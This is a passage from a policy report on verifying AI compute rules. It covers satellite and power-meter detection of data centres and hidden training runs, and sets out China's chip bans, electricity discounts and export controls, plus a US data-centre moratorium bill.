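Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, propose using satellite images, infrared images and electricity data to find undeclared data centres. They point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what states say about their nuclear activities. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how small a data centre can be before such methods fail, and estimate the limit for satellites at about 10 megawatts, the power used by 10,000 H100s.

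The limit comes mainly from the cooling equipment. A site that gives off 10 megawatts of heat usually has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are only economical above 5 to 10 megawatts. The building needs only about 2,000 square metres, and buildings that small rarely have such equipment. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

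A site with 1,000 H100 chips can use air-cooled chillers, long metal boxes that are also found on the roofs of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container and can be cooled by the kind of packaged air conditioning that 43% of American commercial buildings have. An analyst would therefore have no reason to pick out that container in a photograph.

Some evidence for the 10-megawatt limit comes from Joshua Clymer's image classifier, a program that tries to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. But the sample is very small, and a program that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The largest site Clymer's classifier missed drew 3.2 megawatts, and the sample apparently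 had none between that and 10 megawatts, so the true limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

False alarms also matter. If a program wrongly flagged one building in a thousand in a country with a million commercial buildings, inspectors would make 1,000 needless visits.

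Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. Infrared images can show that a building stays at nearly the same temperature all day, which suggests that its computers run constantly, but a bank's data centre would probably look much the same.

### What Epoch AI has found

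The research group Epoch AI has published the most detailed public catalogue of large AI data centres. At its launch in late 2025, the catalogue's 13 American sites held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 15% of the world's total at the time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Koopmanschap and Barten also use 15%, out of 20.2 million chips, as the share that outsiders can find.

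That figure is now out of date. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that its catalogue covered 44% of global AI compute, across 86 sites, in September 2026, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts coverage at 46% by 3 December. The 46% estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The catalogue now covers 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*.

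Epoch AI's researchers usually start with a clue from a news story, a company announcement or a planning document, instead of searching the whole planet. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked at images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and compared the buildings there with a known Amazon site in Indiana. In close-up images they look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and factories don't usually have. They then estimate the site's power from the number and size of the cooling units. They expect about 80% of their estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

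This method works best in the United States, where many local governments put permits online. Most of the sites in the catalogue are there, but two are in Johor. Epoch AI has also estimated the capacity of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Outsiders can therefore estimate the capacity of a big site in China without Chinese help, if they know where it is.

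People searching for AI data centres often don't know where to look. Epoch AI warns that it may be missing many data centres below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a significant amount of compute. Clymer's program began to fail at a tenth of that size, so recognising a data centre in a photograph is apparently easier than finding the right photograph. Some large sites are hard to recognise too. Amazon's standard building has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

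Sales records help show how many chips could be in undiscovered sites. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Of the 4.5 million chips not traced to a company, about 1.1 million were in China and the rest belonged to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

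This limit is loose. If each of the million chips matched an H100, a single site holding them all would draw about a gigawatt and be easy to detect. But the same chips would fill more than 1,300 sites if they were divided into groups of 758, the threshold in the American rule on remote access. Investigators of Megaspeed also found that knowing who owns chips does not establish where they are.

### Why electricity records depend on the host state

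A data centre's electricity demand stays high around the clock, while an office uses much less at night, so an electricity company could search its records for customers with large, steady loads. The list of customers using at least 10 megawatts would be fairly short. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of at least that size worldwide, which is probably too low. The search would also turn up smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 such mines in the United States. Investigators could plausibly check every site on the list.

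A list of sites that draw 1 megawatt would include large hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses as well as data centres. A data centre that draws 100 kilowatts would be one of millions of American businesses that use a similar amount of power, many of which have refrigerators or other equipment that runs all night.

The electricity company has records of a data centre's power use, but a foreign government cannot normally order it to hand them over. The host state can demand the records or collect the information itself, as Malaysia plans to do. An American investigator would then have to ask Malaysia for it. Neither government would learn much this way about a site with its own power station.

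Images and electricity records are most useful together because they fail for different reasons. A 5-megawatt data centre might look like a warehouse from above but use far more electricity than a warehouse. Neither proves what is inside. Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider satellite and aerial images especially helpful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. Those inspections also need the host's consent.

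All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

### The American threshold is thirteen times smaller

The American threshold of 758 H100s, or 0.76 megawatts, is far below the satellite limit of 10 megawatts. A data centre between the two, with 5,000 H100s drawing 5 megawatts, would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 58 days at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier.

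The comparison overstates what satellites can do, because the threshold counts only the chips that restricted customers use. If a data centre in Johor had 100,000 H100s, renting 800 of them to a company from Shenzhen would be enough to require a licence. A satellite image would show the data centre but not who was renting the chips. The 10-megawatt guideline that the Bureau of Industry and Security gave exporters in May 2025 was better suited to what outsiders can find.

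Without the host's help, then, American officials cannot enforce this rule by watching from above, and depend on business records, informants and intelligence agencies.

Images can still help to check what a buyer says. Suppose a company claims to have installed 10,000 H100s at an address in Thailand. An image could show that the address is an empty field, or a building with far too little cooling. It could not confirm the exact number of chips. An estimate of 10 megawatts with an error factor of 1.4 is consistent with anything from about 7 to 14 megawatts, so 3,000 of the chips could be missing without the image showing it.

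A safety rule based on training compute would be somewhat easier to enforce by monitoring power use at first, because the largest training runs need sites far above 10 megawatts. But if better algorithms later let a developer train a dangerous model on 1,000 chips, a government would need the host's cooperation to find the site, or would have to control the chips before they reached it.

### Recognising training by its rhythm

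Suppose the host state does let inspectors attach a power meter to a known data centre. The operator says it uses its chips only for inference, which means running finished models for customers. The inspectors want to know whether the operator is also training a new model.

Training a large model produces a recognisable pattern of power use. Thousands of chips calculate at the same time, exchange their results, then calculate again. They use less power during the exchange, so the whole building's demand rises and falls about once a second. Inference has no such regular pattern, because customers' requests arrive at different times and need different amounts of computation.

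Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a building's power supply could detect the rhythm of a training run. They simulated a data centre in which one large job, either training or inference, took 90% of the peak power for computing and eight small training jobs shared the rest. Detection was difficult because the rhythm of a real training run drifts, for example when one chip overheats and slows down all the others.

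They therefore borrowed a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. The program divides a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds. For each piece, it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, compared with the typical frequency in that range. It then searches for the sequence of frequencies, one per piece, that stands out most, deducting points for jumps between frequencies. This gives a slowly drifting rhythm a higher score than random fluctuations.

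The researchers set the alarm to go off in 1% of recordings of ordinary inference. When the operator did not try to hide training runs, the program detected at least 96% of them, even when the rhythm drifted a great deal. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% of those with a moderate drift.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Electricity companies usually bill from readings taken at intervals of 15 minutes or longer, so their existing records would be useless for this. Inspectors would need a faster meter that the operator could not tamper with.

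Kimpson and colleagues also simulated operators who knew about the program and tried to evade it. They tested eight strategies at various strengths, and in 43 of 46 settings the program still detected at least 95% of recordings. The most effective strategy hid up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but over a full day the program detected 87% of the runs that used it, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per day. In a small experiment on a real chip, training with this strategy took 93% more compute to reach the same result. Nobody has measured how much more compute a large model would need.

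The main weakness is that the data centre was simulated. The training part of the simulation used published measurements, but the researchers had to build the inference part themselves, and companies keep measurements of whole facilities secret. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, honest operators would set off more alarms. Some lawful work has a regular cycle, including large batches of inference run overnight. Even at the intended 1% false-alarm rate, an honest operator would trigger about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute recordings. Inspectors would need to combine many recordings, as the researchers did in their full-day test, before accusing anyone.

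Detecting a training run would also settle few of the legal questions in this field. Training is lawful in most data centres, and a meter on the whole building cannot show whether the tenant doing the training is Malaysian or Chinese. The method would help most where an operator had promised not to train at all.

### How much work a meter can miss

Many AI rules apply above a certain amount of compute, so inspectors may also want to know how many operations the chips performed. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied this with Nvidia A100 chips, the generation before the H100. They found that total energy alone puts only a weak limit on the number of operations.

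The energy used per operation varies. On the A100, it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mainly because the chip can do arithmetic at different levels of precision. The same amount of electricity can therefore power very different amounts of computation.

The researchers calculated the most hidden work that a meter reading could fail to rule out, as a fraction of what the chip could do if it spent the whole period on the type of arithmetic the operator declared. They assumed that inspectors could confirm that type, 16-bit arithmetic in this case. Each declared operation then costs between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, and the cheapest hidden operation costs 0.51. If the declared work takes up a fraction *h* of the chip's capacity, the uncertainty about energy leaves room for hidden work of up to

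(2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 × *h* + 0.26, or about 2.14*h* + 0.26.

The 0.26 comes from uncertainty about the chip's idle power. Hidden work also needs time on the chip, and the time left over allows at most 2(1 − *h*). The factor of 2 reflects that the A100 can do its fastest type of arithmetic twice as quickly as the declared type, which is also why the answer can be greater than 1. The smaller of the two limits applies. Both equal 1.16 when the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity.

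The inspectors could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's declared capacity. This is a worst case that real operators may not be able to reach. In a test on a real chip, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of capacity without using more total energy than an honest run. The true limit is between these two figures.

Inspectors can reduce the bound if they know more, as the researchers show by adding one piece of information at a time:

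| What the inspectors know | Upper bound on hidden work |
|---|---|
| Energy used and the declared type of arithmetic | 1.16 |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from running it again on their own chips | 0.34 |
| Also that any hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two AI workloads the researchers measured | 0.071 |
| Also that the chip's background power is that of a chip in use | 0.059 |

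The lower figures need some caution. Rerunning the work helps only if the inspectors know how fast the operator's chip was clocked, because clock speed affects how much energy the work uses. No method of checking the speed independently is ready for use, and without one the bound stays at about 1. The step to 0.34 also assumes that the inspectors' chips behave almost exactly like the operator's. The step to 0.071, the largest after that, relies on an assumption about what a violator would want to compute, which the inspectors cannot measure.

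Even the best bound, 0.059, could allow substantial hidden computing at a large site. If the same fractions applied to 10,000 H100s, it would leave room for the work of 590 chips, slightly below the American threshold of 758. Those chips could still perform about 10^25 operations in six and a half months. A bound of 0.34 would leave room for the work of 3,400 chips. These are rough illustrations, since the researchers measured individual A100s and have not worked out a bound for a whole facility.

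This study is compatible with the one in which a meter caught nearly every training run, because the two use different information. That study uses the rise and fall of power from one moment to the next, which can reveal the type of work. This one adds up the energy over the whole period, which discards that pattern, and tries to estimate how much computation was done. A meter might show clearly that a data centre was training a model without showing whether the run had used 5 × 10^24 or 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

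Combining chip counts with power metering could help. If inspectors knew that a site had 10,000 H100s and the meter showed training on only ten days, the run could not have exceeded about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, even with every chip at its theoretical maximum, which is below the European threshold. This conclusion would depend on an accurate chip count and on the meter having detected all the training.

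### A sensor on each chip

Inspectors could learn more by measuring closer to the chips. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around a power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of its electric current. The chip ran an AI model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards.

Earlier experiments had mostly used examples to teach a program to recognise AI training. Some did well, including one by Gargiulo and Kulp that distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. Such programs can fail when an operator disguises training in a way that the examples did not include. Kimpson instead recorded the work that the operator was allowed to do and had a program flag anything that looked different, without ever showing it an example of training.

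The program flagged at least 99.9% of five-second recordings that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. On a separate test day, Kimpson inserted episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, into ordinary inference. The program detected all 188 episodes that the recording captured in full, typically within three seconds.

The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for all except about 29 minutes of that time, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms on a busy chip. Even at that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would have more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which might be a harmless scientific calculation.

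The method depends heavily on the original recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the program raised the alarm almost continuously whenever the chip was idle, so inspectors would have noticed the mistake. A recording that included training was much worse, because the program could then miss hidden training while appearing to work normally. Kimpson recommends that inspectors supervise the recording, repeat it on several days, and regularly test the program with training they arrange themselves.

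These checks require extensive access to the data centre. A meter for the whole building could go on its incoming power cable, but a sensor for each chip has to go inside the servers, and inspectors have to be present while the operator demonstrates every kind of work it plans to do. A foreign government could try to get that access by making it a condition of a chip licence.

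## China's power discounts, purchase bans and export controls

A government that makes sensors or inspections a condition of a chip licence assumes that the buyer will still want the chips. Chinese technology companies usually do, but their government has repeatedly stopped them from buying. China rejects American export controls as illegitimate, yet it uses several of the same enforcement points. It checks chips at its ports, varies the price of electricity, and restricts exports of its minerals and AI technology.

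### The Nvidia summons

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China, making it weak enough to comply with American limits. The Trump administration had blocked its sale there in April and agreed to allow it again about two weeks before the summons. The regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions, and said American AI experts considered Nvidia's technology for locating and remotely disabling chips already mature.

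Nvidia replied that its chips had no "backdoors" that would let anyone control them remotely, and the regulator published no evidence that the H20 had one. American lawmakers had proposed requiring location checks in the Chip Security Act, but the bill had not become law, and the H20 apparently did not have the feature China was objecting to.

The objection may have been partly a pretext, since it also helped Chinese chipmakers, but the suspicion behind it isn't absurd. A chip doesn't need a shutdown command to pass a location check, but a buyer in Shenzhen can't easily confirm that it has none, or that a later software update won't add one. American officials who want to keep chips out of China may not mind if China refuses to buy them. The suspicion is a bigger problem for a rule that depends on other countries still buying American chips, because a government in the Gulf or South-East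 Asia could share it.

### Purchase bans and customs checks

Beijing in effect blocked sales of the H20 from about August 2025, according to Reuters reporting in The Business Times' *China’s customs agents are told Nvidia’s H200 chips not permitted*. In September the internet regulator told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. Several had planned to order tens of thousands, according to Euro2day's *Απαγόρευσε η Κίνα τη χρήση τσιπ τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της Nvidia*. Chinese regulators had concluded that domestic chips now performed about as well as the Nvidia models used in China, which were weaker than Nvidia's best chips because American rules kept those out of the country.

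That autumn the Financial Times reported that customs officers were checking chip shipments at major ports. China also banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports*, 2026). Reuters reported at the time that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. The ban is probably the easiest of the restrictions to enforce, because the state pays for the data centres and its officials can inspect the servers.

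The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, so refusing it deprived Chinese companies of more computing power. In January 2026, in the same week that the United States approved its export under licence, Chinese officials told customs agents that the chip could not enter the country and told technology companies not to buy it unless necessary. The officials gave no reasons. One person briefed on the matter told Reuters it was "basically a ban for now". Chinese companies had already ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each, or at least $54 billion in total.

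Beijing relented slightly in August and let ByteDance and Tencent import limited numbers of H200s under case-by-case licences. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company was thought to have American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were stored in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Shipments had barely begun in July, so if that figure is right, most of the chips must have arrived after that.

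The stockpile equals about two-thirds of the 879,000 chips that Washington had approved for Chinese companies by May. At a kilowatt each, the stockpiled chips would need about 600 megawatts, which Hong Kong cannot supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Beijing is keeping the chips idle, although Washington was willing to let Chinese companies use them.

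Beijing has been more relaxed about weaker products. In September 2026 the industry ministry asked companies how many of Nvidia's new RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards they wanted and why. It told some that it intended to approve the purchases, according to NDTV Profit's *China May Let Alibaba Buy Nvidia's RTX Chips, Information Says*. Because most of these restrictions are instructions to companies and customs officers, Beijing can tighten or loosen them within days without changing a law.

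### Half-price electricity for Chinese chips

Provinces have also made Chinese chips cheaper to run. In 2025 three with many data centres, Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, offered large sites up to 50% off their electricity bills if they used Chinese chips, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Sites with Nvidia or other foreign chips did not qualify. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025) attributes the report to the Financial Times and names Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent among the companies whose power costs had risen after the September ban. Inner Mongolia had earlier turned against another heavy user of computing power, cryptocurrency miners.

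The discounts were necessary because most Chinese chips use more power for the same work. TechChannel News' *China cuts data centre energy costs to rev up homegrown chip adoption* reports that they use 30% to 50% more than the H20. A data centre that would draw 10 megawatts with H20s would therefore draw 13 to 15 megawatts with Chinese chips, and a discount of 23% to 33% would cancel the extra cost. With the maximum discount of 50%, the operator would pay 25% to 35% less for electricity than with H20s at the normal rate.

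The savings are small, though. At 7 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the site with H20s would spend about $6.1 million a year on power, and a 15-megawatt site with Chinese chips would spend $4.6 million after the discount. The operator would save $1.5 million a year on a data centre whose chips probably cost hundreds of millions. That might be enough to sway a choice between two similar chips, but it wouldn't make up for a chip that was much worse at training models. The discounts seem better suited to quieting companies' complaints about the purchase bans than to persuading anyone to switch voluntarily.

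A discount is easier to enforce than a ban in one respect, because an operator that wants cheap power has to come forward and show which chips it has, while officials have to look for operators that break a ban. The province would still need to inspect the site, since the operator could hide Nvidia servers among the Chinese ones. It is unclear how much the provinces have paid out, or whether they still offer the discounts a year after these reports.

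### Rare earths and a licence for ten cents

Rare earths are 17 metals used in magnets, chipmaking equipment and weapons. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven of the metals. In October it added five more and, for the first time, extended the rules to products that foreign companies make with Chinese rare earths.

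Under the October rules, a Japanese company would have needed a Chinese licence to sell a magnet to a German customer if listed Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of its value. By contrast, American export law usually does not count American parts worth up to 25% of a foreign product, though it sets stricter limits for some goods and destinations. China also planned to review case by case any export meant for making advanced chips or for AI research with potential military uses.

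China's commerce ministry said the rules protected national security. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, called them a "global supply-chain power grab". China's foreign ministry describes American chip controls in similar terms.

After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended the October rules for a year. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. As part of the same truce, the United States suspended for a year a rule that extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. This is the best evidence that China's counter-controls worked, because Washington suspended an export control to keep the minerals coming. But China had hardly begun to enforce the October rules abroad before suspending them, so it is unknown whether its officials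 could have traced small amounts of minerals such as dysprosium through foreign factories.

The licences for the first seven metals remain in force. China has also suspended, until 27 January 2027, a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which have uses in chips and weapons. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) quotes the analyst Bonnie Glaser, who points out that general licensing and a ban on supplying the American military continue.

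China has its own counterpart to the Entity List. In June 2026 it added ten American companies to it, including two rare earth producers, and banned anyone in any country from passing them Chinese goods with both civilian and military uses, according to *China adds 10 US firms to export control list* (Tao and Qi, 2026).

Withholding minerals can do harm sooner than withholding chips, because a magnet factory uses up its rare earths and has to buy more, while a data centre's installed chips keep running. A stockpile can delay the harm, however, and high prices encourage other countries to open mines and refineries.

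### The draft controls on AI technology

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed controls on exports of 23 AI technologies. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the draft would ban some exports outright, including certain tools for generating malicious code and models trained on the country's most sensitive data. Others would need a licence. These include the weights, source code and design of any model that meets one of three tests:

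- training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the world's top ten on any of several measures, such as performance or usage

As of 20 October, no released Chinese model met the first test, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026). The largest had taken about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a fifth of the threshold. Four recent models met the second test.

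The two tests can give different answers because many Chinese developers save compute by building models that use only a small part of their parameters for each token. The rule of thumb for training compute counts only the parameters used. If a model has 2 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens, training it takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP (6 × 50 billion × 30 trillion). Its developer would need a Chinese licence to export the weights, but the model would fall just below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

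The draft does not cover most of the ways foreigners now use Chinese AI. It exempts technology that is already public, including models whose weights anyone can download. Foreign customers could also keep using a restricted model through an app or over the internet, although installing it on servers abroad would count as an export. New open-source releases and data centres that Chinese companies run abroad could qualify for automatic licences. The commerce ministry says these would let exports proceed once registered, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*.

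Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, asks whether automatic licensing will just add paperwork or give Beijing a new way to control open-source AI. Beijing would have to use that control before a model is released, because it cannot recall published weights. It is well placed to do so, since the developers and their staff are mostly in China.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the ministry's stated aims are to prevent misuse and ensure that AI "remains under human control". The ban on malicious code tools fits those aims. The Indian Express' opinion article *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* argues that much of the rest is about leverage. The draft would restrict chip designs and methods for linking 10,000 chips, which the article considers no misuse risk. It would require a licence to transfer model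 weights, which would make foreign users independent, but leave online access unrestricted, which keeps them dependent on a Chinese provider. The top-ten test also supports this reading, because a popular model is not necessarily dangerous.

Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement, although the controls are not yet final. The requirement also applies when a foreign owner takes control of Chinese technology, so it would cover another sale like that of Manus to Meta.

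### Penalties for obeying foreign rules

China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets Chinese citizens and organisations sue anyone who helps carry out discriminatory foreign restrictions against them. White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* explains that, under regulations from April 2026, the justice ministry can also identify a foreign measure as improper, which makes it illegal to help enforce it. The government can put foreign companies that help enforce such a measure on a list of "malicious entities", freeze their assets in China and stop them from trading there. A companion decree allows investigations and countermeasures against foreign companies that disrupt supplies to Chinese ones, according to Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026).

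China issued its first order against complying with specific American sanctions on 2 May 2026, using rules from 2021. Reed Smith reports that the order, which did not concern chips, protects five Chinese companies that the United States had accused of trading in Iranian oil.

A shipping dispute shows how a company can get caught between the two systems. Morrison Foerster's *China’s Court Takes Expansive View in Applying the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law* (2026) describes how a Hong Kong subsidiary of Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, hired a Singapore carrier in October 2022 to ship its parent's equipment to Panama. The parent was on the American Entity List, but the subsidiary was not subject to American controls. When the goods arrived, the carrier asked who the final recipients were, and the subsidiary said only that some of the goods were going to Venezuela and Nicaragua.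 The carrier judged this too risky under American law and shipped the cargo back to Shanghai in June 2023.

The subsidiary sued there. Under the contract, Singapore law applied and the carrier could return cargo in case of risk. The Shanghai Maritime Court held that the Chinese law overrode the parties' choice and that compliance with American controls was no defence. It ordered the carrier's companies to pay the full value of the goods plus interest. China's Supreme People's Court published the decision in June 2026, which makes it an important reference for later cases.

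The carrier may have been more cautious than American law required, because the Entity List mainly restricts what a listed company can receive, and here the listed company was the sender. But the United States encourages such caution. Under its November 2026 rule on remote access, chip suppliers should treat a customer's refusal to answer as a sign of a restricted use. In Shanghai, the carrier had to pay the price of the whole shipment because it had acted on a similar refusal.

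A data centre operator could face the same choice. Suppose the Norwegian operator that was refused an American licence drops its main tenant, the subsidiary of a Shenzhen company, with two years left on a contract worth $123 million a year. The Shenzhen parent could try to recover the loss in a Chinese court, even if the contract specified Norwegian law. If the operator kept the tenant, the Bureau of Industry and Security could cut off its supply of chips. An operator with no assets or business in China could probably ignore a Chinese judgment, but a server maker that sells in both countries could not.

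Some companies that sell Nvidia chips have told cloud providers to exclude all Chinese customers if they want to keep buying, Singh reports in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*. This demand is stricter than the American rule, which allows rentals below its threshold, so a provider that complied would find it harder to claim that American law had left it no choice.

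### Scarce chips and plentiful power

Nvidia's chief executive says the company's share of China's market for data centre AI chips has fallen from near-monopoly to effectively nothing. Beijing's bans are only part of the cause, because Washington was restricting the same sales. An Nvidia spokesperson blamed both governments in The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. The American explanation for the Chinese bans is that they protect domestic industry. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said in December 2025 that China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted "semiconductor independence".

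The bans have not changed what Chinese companies want to buy. By October 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s. They still wanted the card, mainly for running finished models, even though it is less powerful than the H200. Nvidia told partners they might get only 5% to 10% of what they had asked for.

Chinese chipmakers cannot yet fill the gap. Huawei has gained market share, but American and allied restrictions limit its access to the equipment for making advanced chips. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler of the US Commerce Department estimated that Huawei would produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026. Each 910C performs roughly 80% as many operations per second as an H100, so they would equal about 480,000 H100s, fewer than the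 number of H200s in Hong Kong. The 2026 figure is planned output, and the comparison ignores differences in memory and software.

Electricity constrains China much less than chip supply does. If each Huawei 910C chip drew 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, 600,000 of them would use about 8 terawatt-hours a year. China generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2024, more than twice as much as the United States. It can therefore discount the power used by inefficient chips, but cheap power does not help a company that cannot get enough chips.

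Many Chinese developers have made up for the shortage by renting chips abroad. The total is hard to measure, but the difference in prices gives some indication of the incentive. A rack of Nvidia's B300 chips costs about $600,000 abroad and $2.8 million in China, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. As long as companies could rent in Malaysia, Beijing could keep foreign chips out of its own data centres without depriving its developers of them. The American rule on remote access makes that harder, and Beijing may have to choose between protecting Huawei's market and releasing the H200s in Hong Kong.

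## A US bill to halt data centres and tie chip exports to foreign AI laws

A bill in the US Congress would withhold chips to make other countries regulate AI, whereas the United States and China have mostly withheld chips and minerals to protect their security or gain an advantage in trade. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 25 March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a matching bill in the House on 24 June. The bill would halt construction of AI data centres in the United States until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs and the environment. It would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI to countries without comparable laws.

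### What would have to stop

The bill covers any site "used for the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale", but does not define "at scale". It also covers a site that does no AI work if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and either uses liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack, enough for about twenty H100 chips. A bank's 25-megawatt data centre with liquid cooling would therefore count as an AI data centre. In *Pausing isn't policy*, published in Asterisk, Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge calls this definition too broad. AI made up only about a quarter of data centre work in 2025, and ordinary cloud sites can have dense racks too.

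Under the bill, construction and upgrading could not "commence or proceed", so builders would have to stop work on half-finished data centres and could not start new ones. Existing data centres could keep running. The bill does not define upgrading but treats server racks as part of the data centre, so it is unclear whether owners could install newer chips.

The bill does not limit training. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, an existing site with 100,000 H100s could still do enough training to pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP about every three days.

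The Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on each site's energy, water, finances and wages, and could inspect sites and issue subpoenas. The public would learn much more than it does from the EU's energy reports, which give only totals. But the reports would not have to cover what the chips were computing. The bill also sets no fine for breaking the moratorium, although the department could make future permits depend on compliance.

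### The laws that would end it

To end the moratorium, Congress would have to pass one or more laws that:

- require the federal government to approve AI products as safe and effective before their release
- prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the wealth it creates with the American people
- ensure that new data centres create union jobs, receive no subsidies, do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, and go ahead only if the local community agrees

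One of these laws would also have to explicitly end the moratorium. Some of the conditions would be very hard to meet in full, since almost any large building does some environmental harm. But a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions.

### Who decides whether a foreign law is comparable

The export ban would start on the day the bill became law. The Commerce Secretary would have to ban exports of hardware for AI data centres, or for training or running AI models at scale, to any country without "statutes or regulations that are comparable" to those Congress must pass. The sponsors' summary, *Section by Section* (2026), describes a ban on "US-origin advanced AI chips and computing hardware". The bill is broader and covers every product that contains an integrated circuit, including network switches and storage systems.

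The bill does not say who would judge whether foreign laws are comparable, so the Commerce Department would presumably do it. It also provides no procedure, waiver or criteria, so it is unclear whether a foreign law must match the American one in its aims, wording or results, and whether it must match on every condition or only on most. The American laws that would serve as the standard do not exist yet, so the United States itself would not meet it. The export ban has no end date and could outlast the moratorium.

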